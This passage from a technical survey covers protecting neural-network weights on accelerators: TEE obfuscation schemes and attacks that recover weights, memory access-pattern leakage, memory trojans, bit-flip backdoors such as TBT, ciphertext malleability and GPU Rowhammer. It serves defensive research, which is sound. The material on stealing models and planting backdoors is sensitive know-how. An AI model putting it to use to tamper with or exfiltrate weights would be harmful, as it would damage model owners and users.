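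Zhou and colleagues wrote permutation, scaling, low-rank masks and sparse masks (which change only a few weights) as one formula. They proved that any combination of the four with acceptable overhead is a special case of this formula. The theorem does not show that any scheme is secure. They then attacked the combination of all four on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, testing ten pairings of these models with four datasets.

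| Scheme | Disguise | What stays visible | Average accuracy of substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | All columns, out of order | 90.59% |
| TSQP | Scaling | All directions | 90.53% |
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | Nearly all weights | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | Columns outside a few directions | 90.63% |
| ArrowCloak | Permutation, scaling and mask | Columns outside one direction | 90.33% |
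| Full combination | All four | Most directions and weights | 89.97% |

The attacker reached 91.11 percent without protection and 62.51 percent without any private weights. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences between the schemes are too small to mean much. Zhou and colleagues attacked only the mathematical obfuscation in each scheme, not its complete implementation. The LoRO result shows that low-rank masks are weak, but the attack did not test the reuse of factors across layers.

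### Masks built from a few stored vectors

Like TEESlice, these schemes have to hide the activations that pass between the TEE and the GPU. They usually do it the same way, by adding a random mask *m* to the input and later subtracting *mW* from the output. This is secure if every mask is new, but the TEE has to compute another *mW* for each new mask.

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured the delay on a server with SGX, using the language model LLaMA-3 8B and a scheme like TransLinkGuard. With new masks, the first token of the answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds. The alternative is to store a few secret vectors and their products with *W*, and to make each mask by adding random multiples of those vectors. With ten stored vectors, the first token took 3.6 seconds.

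With a single stored vector, like (1, 2), every mask is a multiple of that vector, such as (3, 6) or (−5, −10), so twice the mask's first number minus its second is always zero. If the attacker calculates the same combination for a masked activation, the mask cancels out. With ten stored vectors and activations of 14,336 numbers, the attacker can find 14,326 independent combinations that no mask affects. The attacker can work out these combinations from about ten observed masks.

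The attacker can learn the secret permutation, and then the weights, by feeding chosen activations to the TEE and cancelling the masks. In simulation, Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's permutation in 6.2 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model and 101 minutes for one with 405 billion. The stolen copy of the smaller model was exactly as accurate as the original on a set of mathematics problems, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

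The attack works on models that have no public relative, which ArrowMatch cannot handle, but it requires an attacker who can choose the TEE's inputs. *Game of Arrows* considers an attacker who only observes. Storing more vectors only lengthens the attack proportionally, and covering every direction would require a table larger than the weight matrix.

### Schemes that mix columns

ArrowMatch and Collapse both depend on each disguised column coming from a single original column. Newer schemes combine several columns into one. Zhou and colleagues proposed one that mixes both rows and columns using matrices that are mostly zeros, so undoing the mixing takes little computation. Against this scheme, Collapse's substitute models were on average no better than the baseline, although in one case they reached 1.31 times the baseline's accuracy. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the new scheme,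 and they explicitly do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

In the prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the extension and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's arithmetic took only about five milliseconds with the extension and six with ArrowCloak. Most of the remaining time was spent moving data and undoing the obfuscation in TEE software written in Python, so a better implementation could probably be much faster.

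*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) mixes columns within small groups using Householder matrices, which represent reflections that the TEE can easily undo by applying them again. It then shuffles the result and repeats both steps. Disguised activations can pass through several layers before returning to the TEE, which makes SLIM up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes. The evidence for its security is experimental, and its summary of results mentions no proof that recovering the weights is hard.

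*MirageNet* protects image-recognition networks, whose convolution layers consist of small grids of weights called kernels. The scheme subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels from each real one. The GPU processes the altered kernels, the random ones and some decoys, and the TEE uses the secret mixture to restore the output. In tests, substitutes reached 0.56 times the baseline's accuracy against MirageNet and 1.14 times against GroupCover, an older scheme that mixes columns. MirageNet ran at about 71 percent of the speed of a plain combination of TEE and GPU, while GroupCover ran at 56 percent.

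As in SEAL's security test, a result below the baseline suggests that the simulated attacker used the weights badly. The published algorithm also subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer. Subtracting one altered kernel from another cancels the mixture and leaves the difference between the two real kernels, apart from the order of their channels. This weakness resembles the shared mask that exposed ArrowCloak, and Zheng and colleagues do not report an attack that uses it. The paper is also unfinished, with a placeholder in its abstract where an overhead figure should be.

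### Ciphers, failed attacks and integrity

An attacker must obtain the key to read AES-encrypted weights, or break a cipher that cryptographers have studied for decades. Masks can protect activations just as strongly. If the TEE converts activations to whole numbers modulo a large prime and adds a new random number to each, the masked values reveal nothing about the originals. If the TEE generates those random numbers with a cipher, the protection is as strong as that cipher.

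The disguised weights have no comparable guarantee. The only evidence that the schemes above keep weights secret is that particular attacks failed, and later attacks soon broke some of them. Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak about a year after its publication, and Collapse defeated LoRO's mask even sooner. SLIM and the extension by Zhou and colleagues may be more secure because they remove the weakness behind the earlier attacks, but nobody has shown that they have no other weaknesses. Obfuscation can still deter casual copying on hardware without stronger protection.

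Obfuscation alone does not protect the weights' integrity. If an attacker changes the 6 in the example's disguised matrix to 7, the GPU returns 23 instead of 22, and the TEE converts this to 11.5 instead of 11 without detecting the change. The attacker can damage the model this way even without knowing which original weight has changed.

Soter and TSQP also check results by mixing the real inputs with test vectors for which the TEE knows the correct results. To save work, the TEE makes each test vector from a small stored set, ten in Soter, so Saini and colleagues could recognise the test vectors in the same way as the masks. An attacker who does this can process the tests correctly and falsify everything else. *Game of Arrows* instead uses Freivalds' algorithm, as TEESlice does. This check works equally well whether or not the weights are obfuscated.

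## Hiding the memory layout and access pattern

Encryption and weight obfuscation change the data stored in memory, but not the accelerator's access pattern. Every DRAM access needs an address and a read or write command, so someone probing the bus can record which locations the accelerator uses, in what order and when, and how much data it moves. On a CPU, this information was enough to recover a spell-checker's input from an SGX enclave. On an accelerator, it can reveal the neural network's structure, because that structure determines the order of operations.

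### Working out a network's shape from its traffic

Most research on this leak builds on *Reverse engineering convolutional neural networks through side-channel information leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018). In the paper's threat model, the attacker can run the network and watch the memory bus but cannot decrypt anything. Each layer reads what the previous layer wrote, so the first read of a newly written address marks the start of a new layer. The attacker can tell weights from activations because the accelerator never writes to the weights during inference.

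Suppose an attacker sees the following traffic from a small made-up network. The network processes a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, stores one byte per value and has no bias terms.

| Layer | Activations read | Weights read | Activations written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 144 | 12,544 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 4,608 | 6,272 |

For a convolution layer with square filters and square outputs:

weights = (filter width)² × input channels × output channels

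output = (output width)² × output channels

The grey image has one channel, so the square of the first layer's filter width, multiplied by the number of output channels, is 144. The filters could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 values wide. Only a width of 3, with 16 output channels, gives an output whose width is a whole number no larger than the image's (12,544 / 16 = 28²), so the attacker now knows the first layer's dimensions.

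The second layer has 16 input channels, so its filter area times its number of output channels is 4,608 / 16 = 288. This fits either 3-by-3 filters with 32 output channels or 6-by-6 filters with 8. The attacker can train a network of each kind and keep the more accurate one.

Hua and colleagues narrowed AlexNet's possible structures to 24. When trained, these reached between 46.5 and 58.8 percent accuracy, compared with 57.3 percent for the real one, so even a wrong guess could be useful. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes a later attack that fully recovered the structures of well-known networks on accelerators that reuse data in two common ways.

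Some accelerators also leak information about the weights. Many networks replace negative outputs with zero, and some chips reduce memory traffic by not writing these zeros. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes how Hua and colleagues used these missing writes in an attack. The attacker sets all inputs but one to zero and slowly changes the remaining one until an extra write appears, which shows that an output has just crossed zero. If this happens when the input is 4, then 4 × weight + bias = 0, so the weight is −1/4 of the bias. Repeating this for other inputs gives each weight's ratio to the bias, even though the weights and outputs are encrypted.

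### Three ways to hide the pattern

A secret placement scatters the data across memory when the model is compiled or loaded, and some schemes move the data again while the model is in use. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) goes further by replacing each access with a sequence of accesses that looks the same whichever address the chip needs. In a common version, the chip reads every block on a randomly chosen path through a tree of encrypted blocks, takes the block it needs, assigns that block to a new random path, then re-encrypts everything and writes it back.

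| Remedy | What an observer learns from one run | What many runs add |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed secret placement | Amounts of data, timing, and which reads follow which writes | A reliable map of the addresses, and any accesses that change with the input |
| Changing placement | Amounts of data, timing, and when the chip moves data | Better estimates of the amounts, but old address maps stop working |
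| Oblivious RAM | Total number of accesses and their timing | How those totals vary with the input |

Random placement does not hide a write followed by a read of the same address, so the first attack above still finds the layer boundaries. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, 2019) therefore combines random placement with oblivious shuffling. In the simplest kind of oblivious shuffle, the chip reads a group of addresses in order, rearranges and re-encrypts the data internally, and writes to the same addresses in order. The bus traffic looks the same for every rearrangement, so an observer cannot tell which one the chip chose.

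To save time, Liu and colleagues shuffled only 64 to 512 addresses around each layer boundary and added dummy accesses there. They simulated four small convolutional networks. Without protection, each network's memory traffic was consistent with at most eight structures. The full defence increased that number by many orders of magnitude. It added an average of 4.5 percent to memory accesses with the smallest shuffles and 39 percent with the largest.

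ORAM gives the strongest guarantee, but the number of memory accesses it makes for each one requested grows at least logarithmically with memory size. For 140 GB of weights in 64-byte blocks, the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks is about 31, although the bound does not specify the constant factor. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, put ORAM's latency at about ten times the normal level. This would greatly slow a language model that already spends much of its time waiting for memory. ORAM also needs dummy accesses or delays to hide how long each layer takes.

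### Disguising the network or its traffic

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) changes the network itself, so it needs no new hardware. It splits some layers, pads others with extra channels, and adds new layers that pass their input through unchanged. The outputs stay the same, but the traffic and timing look like those of a different network. A search algorithm chooses the changes that cause an attack model to make the most errors within a limit on the extra running time.

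On an NVIDIA GPU, the attack's reconstruction of ResNet-18 differed from the real structure by 44 layer edits, and inference took only 2 percent longer. In another test, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 and 93.

Ahmadi and colleagues then trained a translation model to reverse the disguise, using 2,000 pairs of original and disguised networks produced with the tool. This roughly halved the average error in the recovered layer sequences, and a copy built from one recovered structure lost only 1.4 percent in accuracy. Choosing the disguising changes at random made the attack about half as effective. Che and Wang (2022) point out in *DNNCloak* that an attacker may not need to undo the changes, since the disguised structure is itself a working network design.

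DNNCloak changes the traffic in hardware:

- It divides each layer into an average of 32 parts and makes each part reread and rewrite the previous part's output, which creates false layer boundaries.
- It keeps a varying share of the activations in a 32 KB on-chip buffer, so the traffic no longer shows their full size.
- It adds dummy accesses to layers that use memory less often.
- It scrambles addresses with a small keyed circuit.

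For AlexNet, Che and Wang calculated that the number of possible structures rose from 24 to 1.28 × 10<sup>13</sup>. In simulations of four image-recognition networks, hiding the structure increased memory time by 26 percent. They report that the complete design took 14 percent less memory time than an unprotected chip, but this was because it also removed the smallest 40 percent of the weights, which an unprotected accelerator could also do. The design leaves weight values readable and encrypts only their positions within each filter, so an attacker with a related public model might be able to restore their order.

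### Fixed noise and repeated measurements

An attacker can average out dummy accesses by running the model often enough. For example, the first layer of VGG16 reads 150,528 input values. If a defence adds a random number of accesses averaging 22,400, the observed average approaches 172,928. An attacker who knows the chip's design can subtract 22,400 to get the real size.

In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) combined this method with knowledge of typical network shapes to attack six earlier defences, including NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak. They report breaking all six within 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip. Part of their attack on DNNCloak relies on finding dummy writes that leave the stored ciphertext unchanged, so that part should fail against counter mode, where every write produces a new ciphertext.

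The same researchers had already tried compression as a disguise in *SparseLock* (2023), which responded to HuffDuff, an attack on chips that compress away zeros. The attacker sends images with a single non-zero pixel and counts the non-zero outputs. How a filter overlaps the image's edge depends on its width, so moving the pixel towards the edge reveals the filter size.

SparseLock compresses and encrypts each tile, then packs several tiles into a 60 KB bin. The chip always reads and writes whole bins, filling any empty space with dummy data, so an observer cannot see the size of a single tile. The HuffDuff attack narrowed VGG16 to between 40 and 70 candidates, while SparseLock restored the search space to about 5 × 10<sup>98</sup>. In simulation, the chip ran 1.7 times as fast as the unprotected baseline, compared with 2.5 times as fast with compression alone, so the protection reduced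 speed by about a third.

NeuroPlug also packs compressed data into equal bins. It gives each bin the same processing time and stores the settings of its random noise with the secret model key, not in the chip's design. The attacker then observes

traffic = compression ratio × real size + noise

The compression ratio depends on the data and the hidden weights, so averaging removes the random variation but leaves an unknown factor. For VGG16, the estimated search space was about 10<sup>70</sup>, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> with noise alone.

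In simulation, NeuroPlug ran 15 percent faster than DNNCloak and little slower than an unprotected chip without compression. The protection apparently cancelled most of the gain from compression, which alone again gave a 2.5-fold speedup. The extra circuits add 1.6 mm² to a 5.5 mm² accelerator.

The two studies also used a statistic called mutual information to measure how much the traffic still reveals about a network's dimensions. Lower values mean less leakage.

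| Design | Total traffic | Distance from write to read |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.898 | 0.859 |
| DNNCloak | 0.846 | 0.635 |
| SparseLock | 0.749 | 0.331 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.436 | 0.456 |
| Random data | 0.234 | 0.324 |

Shrivastava and Sarangi describe NeuroPlug's leakage as very similar to that of a random source, but its score for total traffic is almost twice the random source's. They acknowledge that an observer can still tell that a network has skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers. Neither study includes results for a language model.

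### Scattering a language model across GPU memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses a different problem, the theft of a language model's weights from a rented GPU. The model's owner controls and trusts the serving software, the host machine and the drivers. The attacker is outside that system and could be another host in the datacenter, another customer's GPU on the same network, or a person with a probe on PCIe, the link between the CPU and GPU.

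Each of these attackers might obtain raw bytes from the link or from the GPU's memory, where the weights are usually unencrypted. They don't have the software's records of where each tensor is stored, but they normally don't need them, because PyTorch and vLLM, the standard serving software, place weights in long contiguous runs and in a predictable order.

CloakLM disrupts this layout in three ways, using about 300 lines of code and no new hardware:

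- **Layer order:** It loads the layers in random order and gives them shuffled virtual addresses, which are the addresses that programs use.
- **Physical pages:** It scatters each tensor across 2 MB pages of physical memory. The GPU's page tables translate between the two kinds of address, so the model's calculations do not change. CloakLM can repeat this shuffle while the model is running.
- **Link traffic:** It fills unused PCIe capacity with harmless transfers, which slow down an attacker who is copying memory over the same link.

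The researchers tested speed on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and two Qwen 3 models with 14 and 30 billion. The paper calls the L40S's memory HBM, but the card uses GDDR6. For Llama, the share of address ranges stored in contiguous physical pages fell from 91 to 2 percent.

To test the layout, the researchers copied the GPU's memory and tried different orders of the contiguous pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They assumed the attacker already knew the architecture. They rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time with it. The 32 pages of such a model can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> ways.

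The PCIe test was more limited because the researchers simulated the probe by recording transfers in software and targeted a small image classifier with two possible answers. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Neither shuffle measurably slowed individual steps of text generation. Moving the physical pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and overall performance stayed stable when this happened once every 1,500 steps. The dummy PCIe traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-weight model and 36 seconds to that of the largest. It lengthened a 48 GB copy from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short for a model that may stay in memory for days.

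Jain and colleagues say that their goal is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The test attacker used little information from the weights. A 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights in plaintext. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker could probably match each page to its public original, much as ArrowMatch matched disguised columns, and would not need to guess the order. Repeated shuffling would not prevent this, because each page's contents stay the same and can still be matched after the page moves.

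CloakLM also does not hide the order in which the GPU reads its memory. A dense language model runs its layers in the same order for every token, so a memory trojan that can observe these reads could recover the approximate order of the scattered pages while the model processes a single token. Jain and colleagues consider attackers who can see transfers over PCIe or copies of the memory, but not these reads.

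### When the architecture is already public

All the networks in these tests have published structures. Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate the search space for ResNet-18 at 10<sup>196</sup>, but an attacker who tries well-known networks first would need only a few guesses. Many developers also publish their models' architectures. Hua, Zhang and Suh later helped to design GuardNN, which deliberately gives the network's graph to an untrusted host.

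For a dense network with a public architecture, hiding the access pattern does little to protect confidentiality. The accelerator reads the same tensors in the same order for every input of the same size, so the addresses reveal nothing about the weights or the user's data. They mainly reveal the length of the input and output, and where each tensor is stored. Knowing these locations could help a trojan alter particular weights.

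When memory accesses depend on the data, they can reveal information about the weights even to an attacker who already knows the architecture. The attack on skipped zeros, for example, can recover ratios between weights. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, demonstrated a similar attack on a small neural network inside an SGX enclave. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and controlled the operating system, which let the attacker record memory accesses after every instruction.

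Common software for computing exponentials runs different code for different ranges of numbers. Spielman and colleagues found the inputs at which the code path changed and used them to recover all the first-layer weights and biases of a network with 11 inputs. About 20 runs per weight gave an average error below 1 percent. The result shows how dangerous data-dependent access can be, but the same attack may not work on an accelerator, where a bus probe would capture much less detail.

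Expert-routed language models have this problem on a larger scale. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 256 experts, and uses eight experts per layer for each token. There are about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ways to choose eight experts from 256, so one token's choices could reveal up to 49 bits per layer, or roughly 2,900 bits in total. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 17 bits. The actual leak would be far smaller because the choices in different layers are related, but it might still expose parts of a private prompt. CloakLM's largest test model uses experts, but Jain and colleagues measured only its speed.

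Keeping the experts at fixed secret addresses would offer little protection, because an attacker who can send prompts to the model could learn which addresses it reads for particular words without knowing which experts are stored there. Each time the experts were shuffled, the attacker would have to relearn these addresses. Reading all 256 experts for every token would completely hide which ones the model uses, but would require 32 times as much expert traffic. On a busy server, other users' requests partly hide each user's access pattern, because the accelerator processes many tokens together and reads each expert once for all the tokens that need it.

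## Whether protected memory stops a trojan from altering weights

A memory trojan that targets a model's weights has to act at a useful moment, find the right weights, write values that have the intended effect, and avoid detection. Encryption, authentication tags, freshness checks and layout randomization each make some of these tasks harder, but encryption alone does little to stop the trojan from writing values that have the intended effect.

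### A trojan in the memory controller

*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a trojan for accelerators that recognise images. The trojan sits in the memory controller. Chip companies often buy the controller's design from outside suppliers, and the attacker in the paper is one of these suppliers. The attacker knows nothing about the neural network or the software that runs it, but every read and write passes through the controller, so the trojan has access to the addresses, request types and data.

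A particular image activates the trojan, so the trojan first has to find the input image in the memory traffic. This is difficult because the image makes up only 1.23 percent of the traffic for AlexNet. The trojan finds the image by counting reads and writes. Writes cluster near the end of each layer, and the last layers read far more than they write because they have large weight matrices and few outputs. The accelerator reads a new image after the last layer.

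The trigger image is a fractal, a pattern that repeats the same shapes at different scales. Each memory request carries 64 bytes, which hold a square of 8 by 8 pixels. The trojan converts each square to black and white, keeps one as a reference and counts how many others match it in about 90 percent of their pixels. If enough squares match, the trojan activates.

*Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the work, tested the trigger on distorted images. The trigger still worked 91 percent of the time after heavy cropping, rotation and blurring. About 0.02 percent of 1.28 million ordinary photographs also activated the trojan, but none did when the trojan used two reference squares.

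Once active, the trojan replaces some activations with zeros as the controller writes them to memory. It does not change the weights, so the damage is temporary. Replacing 30 percent of the activations in the convolution layers reduced the accuracy of a ResNet network by 95 percent. The 2020 version can also insert a 16-by-16-pixel patch into the input image and blank out the area around it. Networks then chose the attacker's class more than 60 percent of the time, even when the attacker had not used them to design the patch.

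The first version of the circuit would take up about 800 square micrometres, or 0.09 percent of the controller. Hu and colleagues designed the circuit in enough detail to calculate its size, but they simulated its effects on the networks in software.

Encryption would disrupt part of this attack if the engine encrypted the data before they reached the controller. The trojan could still find the input image by counting reads and writes, but it could not recognise the fractal. If black and white pixels are equally likely in the ciphertext, two squares would match closely enough by chance less than once in 20 billion comparisons.

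An attacker with a different trigger could still use the same payload. In counter mode, a block of zeros decrypts to the pad, so the accelerator would compute with random numbers instead of zeros. Authentication tags would detect the change. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss tags. The only defence they consider is oblivious RAM, which they call impractical because it adds memory traffic.

### How few bits an attacker has to change

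Altering the weights has a longer-lasting effect because the accelerator uses the altered values for every input until someone reloads the model. Several studies show that very few changes are enough.

In *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan), Rakin, He and Fan (2019) planted a backdoor in a trained network by flipping bits in its weights. They first found the inputs to the last layer that most influenced the attacker's chosen class. They then computed a small visual pattern that makes those inputs large, and retrained only the weights connected to them. Finally, they compared the old and new weights to find which bits to flip.

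The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a pattern that covers about a tenth of the image. The network's accuracy was 91.9 percent before the attack.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped, out of 88 million | Images with the pattern sent to the chosen class | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.70% | 79.54% |
| 24 | 84 | 91.93% | 82.28% |
| 97 | 413 | 93.23% | 89.09% |
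| 188 | 803 | 95.62% | 89.23% |

An owner who regularly tests the model might notice the loss of accuracy after 84 flips, but would be less likely to notice the smaller loss after 413. The attacker must know every weight in the model and have a small set of sample images, in this case 128.

Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, developed an attack that needs no pattern in the input. Flipping 27 of ResNet-18's 88 million weight bits made the network classify every test image of a hen as a goose, while its accuracy on the other classes was 59.35 percent. They demonstrated the attack on a real computer with DDR3 memory. They also cite an earlier attack in which 13 flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.1 percent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

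These attacks require the attacker to know a lot about the model. *Tossing in the Dark* (USENIX Security 2024) covers the case where the attacker has only partial knowledge.

A hardware trojan could use a list of bit positions like the one from the TBT attack. Identifying one bit among 88 million takes 27 bits, so a list of 84 positions would take up less than 300 bytes. The circuit could flip the same bits on every read without having to recognise any images, and the attacker could activate the backdoor later by showing the network the trigger pattern.

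Weights are easy to find in unencrypted memory. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes a program with administrator rights on the victim's computer that searched memory for the first eight bytes of a known set of weights, then overwrote selected values. A trojan that can read only ciphertext can't search this way, because it can't predict how those eight bytes will be encrypted. It has to find the weights by their address or by when the accelerator reads them.

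### Changing an encrypted weight without the key

Counter mode encrypts data by XORing it with a secret pad, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The example below uses an eight-bit weight with the value 5.

| Value | Bits | Meaning as a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0000 0101 | 5 |
| Secret pad | 1011 0110 | – |
| Ciphertext | 1011 0011 | – |
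| Ciphertext with its first bit flipped | 0011 0011 | – |
| Altered weight after decryption | 1000 0101 | −123 |

In the usual format for signed eight-bit numbers, the first bit counts as −128. Flipping that bit in the encrypted weight changes 5 to −123, whatever the pad is. The trojan doesn't need the key or the original value, so a list of bit positions from an attack like TBT works just as well on encrypted weights as on unencrypted ones.

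An attacker who knows the original weight can do more than flip a bit blindly. They can replace the weight with any value they choose:

new ciphertext = old ciphertext XOR old weight XOR new weight

For example, the trojan changes 5 to 77 by flipping the two bits in which 0000 0101 and 0100 1101 differ. An attacker who knows every weight and its location could replace the entire model with another of the same shape. The attacker could compute the pads from the old ciphertext and the old weights, so the accelerator would decrypt the replacement correctly.

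Many deployed models have public weights, which the attacker can download. The software that loads a model usually puts its weights in a predictable order. For a private model fine-tuned from a public one, the attacker can use the public weights as guesses. If a guess differs from the real weight in some bits, only those bits of the written value will be wrong. For example, if the real weight is 5 and the attacker guesses 4, an attempt to write 77 produces 76.

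AES-XTS gives the attacker much less control, because flipping any bit of the ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which holds 16 eight-bit weights. Each attempt has a one in 256 chance of giving a particular weight the desired value, and it replaces the other 15 weights in the block with random values. Planting a precise backdoor this way would be very difficult.

Simple sabotage is still possible, especially with floating-point weights. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, most of which normally have magnitudes well below 2. Scrambling a weight has a 50 percent chance of setting its highest exponent bit, which makes its magnitude at least 2 and possibly thousands. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight weights is 255 in 256. Eight-bit integer weights are more robust because a scrambled value still falls between −128 and 127.

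Neither mode detects the change. A system that encrypts its weights without authenticating them can keep them secret but still compute with values an attacker chose.

### The four tasks under each protection

The table applies when the trojan is outside the encryption engine and the engine checks each block before the accelerator uses it. The first three columns are for counter mode. The last column shows what layout randomization adds without tags.

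| Task | Encryption alone | Encryption and tags | Encryption, tags and freshness | Layout randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at a useful moment | Hides triggers in the data, but not in timing or traffic | Same | Same | Hides triggers based on fixed addresses |
| Find the right weights | Prevents searching by value, but not by address | Same | Same | Makes stored addresses useless until the trojan relearns them |
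| Write a useful value | Allows chosen bit flips | Allows only old data from the same address | Prevents it | No effect |
| Avoid detection | No check | Detects changed or moved data, but not old data | Detects changed, moved and old data | No check |

Tags make the biggest difference. Even if the trojan acts at the right moment and finds the right weight, it cannot compute a matching tag without the key, so the accelerator will reject the altered weight.

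Layout randomization protects against a trojan that carries a fixed list of addresses, because the trojan would flip the wrong bits after each shuffle. However, a trojan could instead find a weight by counting reads from the start of each pass through the model. If the accelerator reads its tiles in a fixed order, the same weight always arrives at the same count. A 32-bit counter would be large enough for 140 GB of weights in 64-byte blocks. On a GPU, where many threads read memory at once, the order probably varies enough to make counting less precise. To defeat this method completely, the accelerator would have to randomize its read order or use oblivious RAM.

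### Trojans that the checks can miss

None of the protections in the table works if the encryption engine is between the memory controller and the chip's pins, because a trojan in the controller then has access to plaintext. The trojan designed by Zhao and colleagues could recognise its trigger image in that plaintext. A similar trojan could alter weights after the engine had checked them, or activations before the engine computed their tags.

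A company that buys its controller from an outside supplier should therefore put the engine between the controller and the compute array. The controller then handles only ciphertext, although a trojan in the array would still have access to plaintext. For GuardNN, Hua and colleagues rule out such trojans by requiring a trusted manufacturer to design and make the accelerator and by assuming that an attacker cannot observe or change anything inside it.

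A trojan in a memory chip can replay earlier weights by ignoring new writes, as the DDRop attack did, so it doesn't need to store a copy. If it did this for just one layer, the model would have a mixture of old and new weights that the owner has never tested.

Version numbers kept on the chip prevent a trojan from replaying old data from memory. GuardNN resets its counters to zero at the start of every session, so it also needs a new memory encryption key each time. Otherwise, a version number from an earlier session could become valid again.

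Memory protection cannot help if the attacker replaces the model before it reaches the accelerator. If the host supplies an old but genuine copy of the encrypted model file, the accelerator imports it and gives the outdated weights a current version number. GuardNN hashes the weights when it imports them and includes the hash in the signed record of the computation. The user can detect the substitution only by comparing that hash with the intended model's hash.

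A trojan could also return one layer's weights when the accelerator reads another's. Both sets are genuine and may have the same version number, since MGX and GuardNN use one number for all the weights. But their addresses differ, so in counter mode the swapped weights decrypt to noise, and a tag that covers the address reveals the swap.

This protection depends on the accelerator requesting the right address. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and flips bits in the page table, which translates a program's addresses into physical memory addresses. A request for one block of weights then returns a different block. If the memory tags tie each block only to its physical address, the returned block passes the check, because it is the correct block for the address the hardware read.

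Designers can prevent this by authenticating the page table as well, so that the hardware detects the flipped bits. They can also include each block's layer and position in its tag, as SeDA does. The accelerator then checks that it has received the weights it needs for the calculation, even if the page table redirected the request. This check works only if the layer and position come from a trusted schedule, not from the altered page table.

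A trigger based only on timing is the hardest to remove. A trojan can count memory accesses or clock cycles and activate after a fixed number, without reading any data. Someone who can send requests to a language model could also signal the trojan through prompt length. Longer prompts cause more memory traffic, so a secret sequence of long and short prompts would produce a recognisable pattern on the bus. Encryption and tags do not change this pattern, and moving the data to other addresses does not hide its volume.

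A memory chip may leave the factory years before anyone trains the model it will store, so the trojan cannot contain a list of that model's vulnerable bits. The attacker could use the same method to send the list later, by varying the memory traffic. This would be slow, but fast enough for a list of a few hundred bytes. With tags and freshness in place, the trojan could receive the list and activate, but it still could not make the accelerator accept an altered weight.

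The trojan could still make the accelerator fail. Flipping any bit of an authenticated block makes the authentication check fail, and rereading the block doesn't help if the trojan flips the bit each time. This interrupts service in a datacenter, and in a car, a failure at a moment chosen by the attacker could be dangerous even though the accelerator never uses a wrong weight. Cryptography cannot make a faulty memory chip return its data, so a system that has to keep running needs a spare copy of the weights in another chip.

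Frequent failures would also reveal which chip is responsible, so an attacker who wants to keep the trojan hidden has to use it rarely. Isolated failures would look like ordinary memory errors.

### Corrupted memory in real GPUs

The Rowhammer attacks on GPUs are the closest available evidence of what altered memory can do on real AI hardware. They require no malicious circuit, but they give the attacker far less control than a trojan would. Only certain memory cells flip, and each usually flips in only one direction.

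Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first such attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory and its error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. They found eight bits they could flip across four of the card's memory banks. The attacker, an ordinary user sharing the GPU with the victim, arranged for the victim's weights to occupy the vulnerable cells.

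The researchers attacked five image-recognition networks with 16-bit weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight eliminated nearly all of a network's accuracy. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.26 to 0.08 percent. Flipping less important bits had almost no effect. The attacker could not choose which weight to damage, but could move the victim's data and try again. Eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by more than 99 percent on average.

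Memory encryption alone would not have prevented this. Six of the eight vulnerable cells could change only from 0 to 1, and the highest exponent bit of an unencrypted weight is almost always 0. In counter mode, the stored bit would be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so these cells would flip only about half the time. But cells that change from 1 to 0 would also become useful to the attacker, because flipping the encrypted bit in either direction would set the weight's exponent bit to 1. Under AES-XTS, a flip would scramble eight weights, and at least one of them would almost certainly become too large.

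ECC would have stopped all the attacks, because each flipped a single bit. It stores check bits with the data, which let the GPU correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence.

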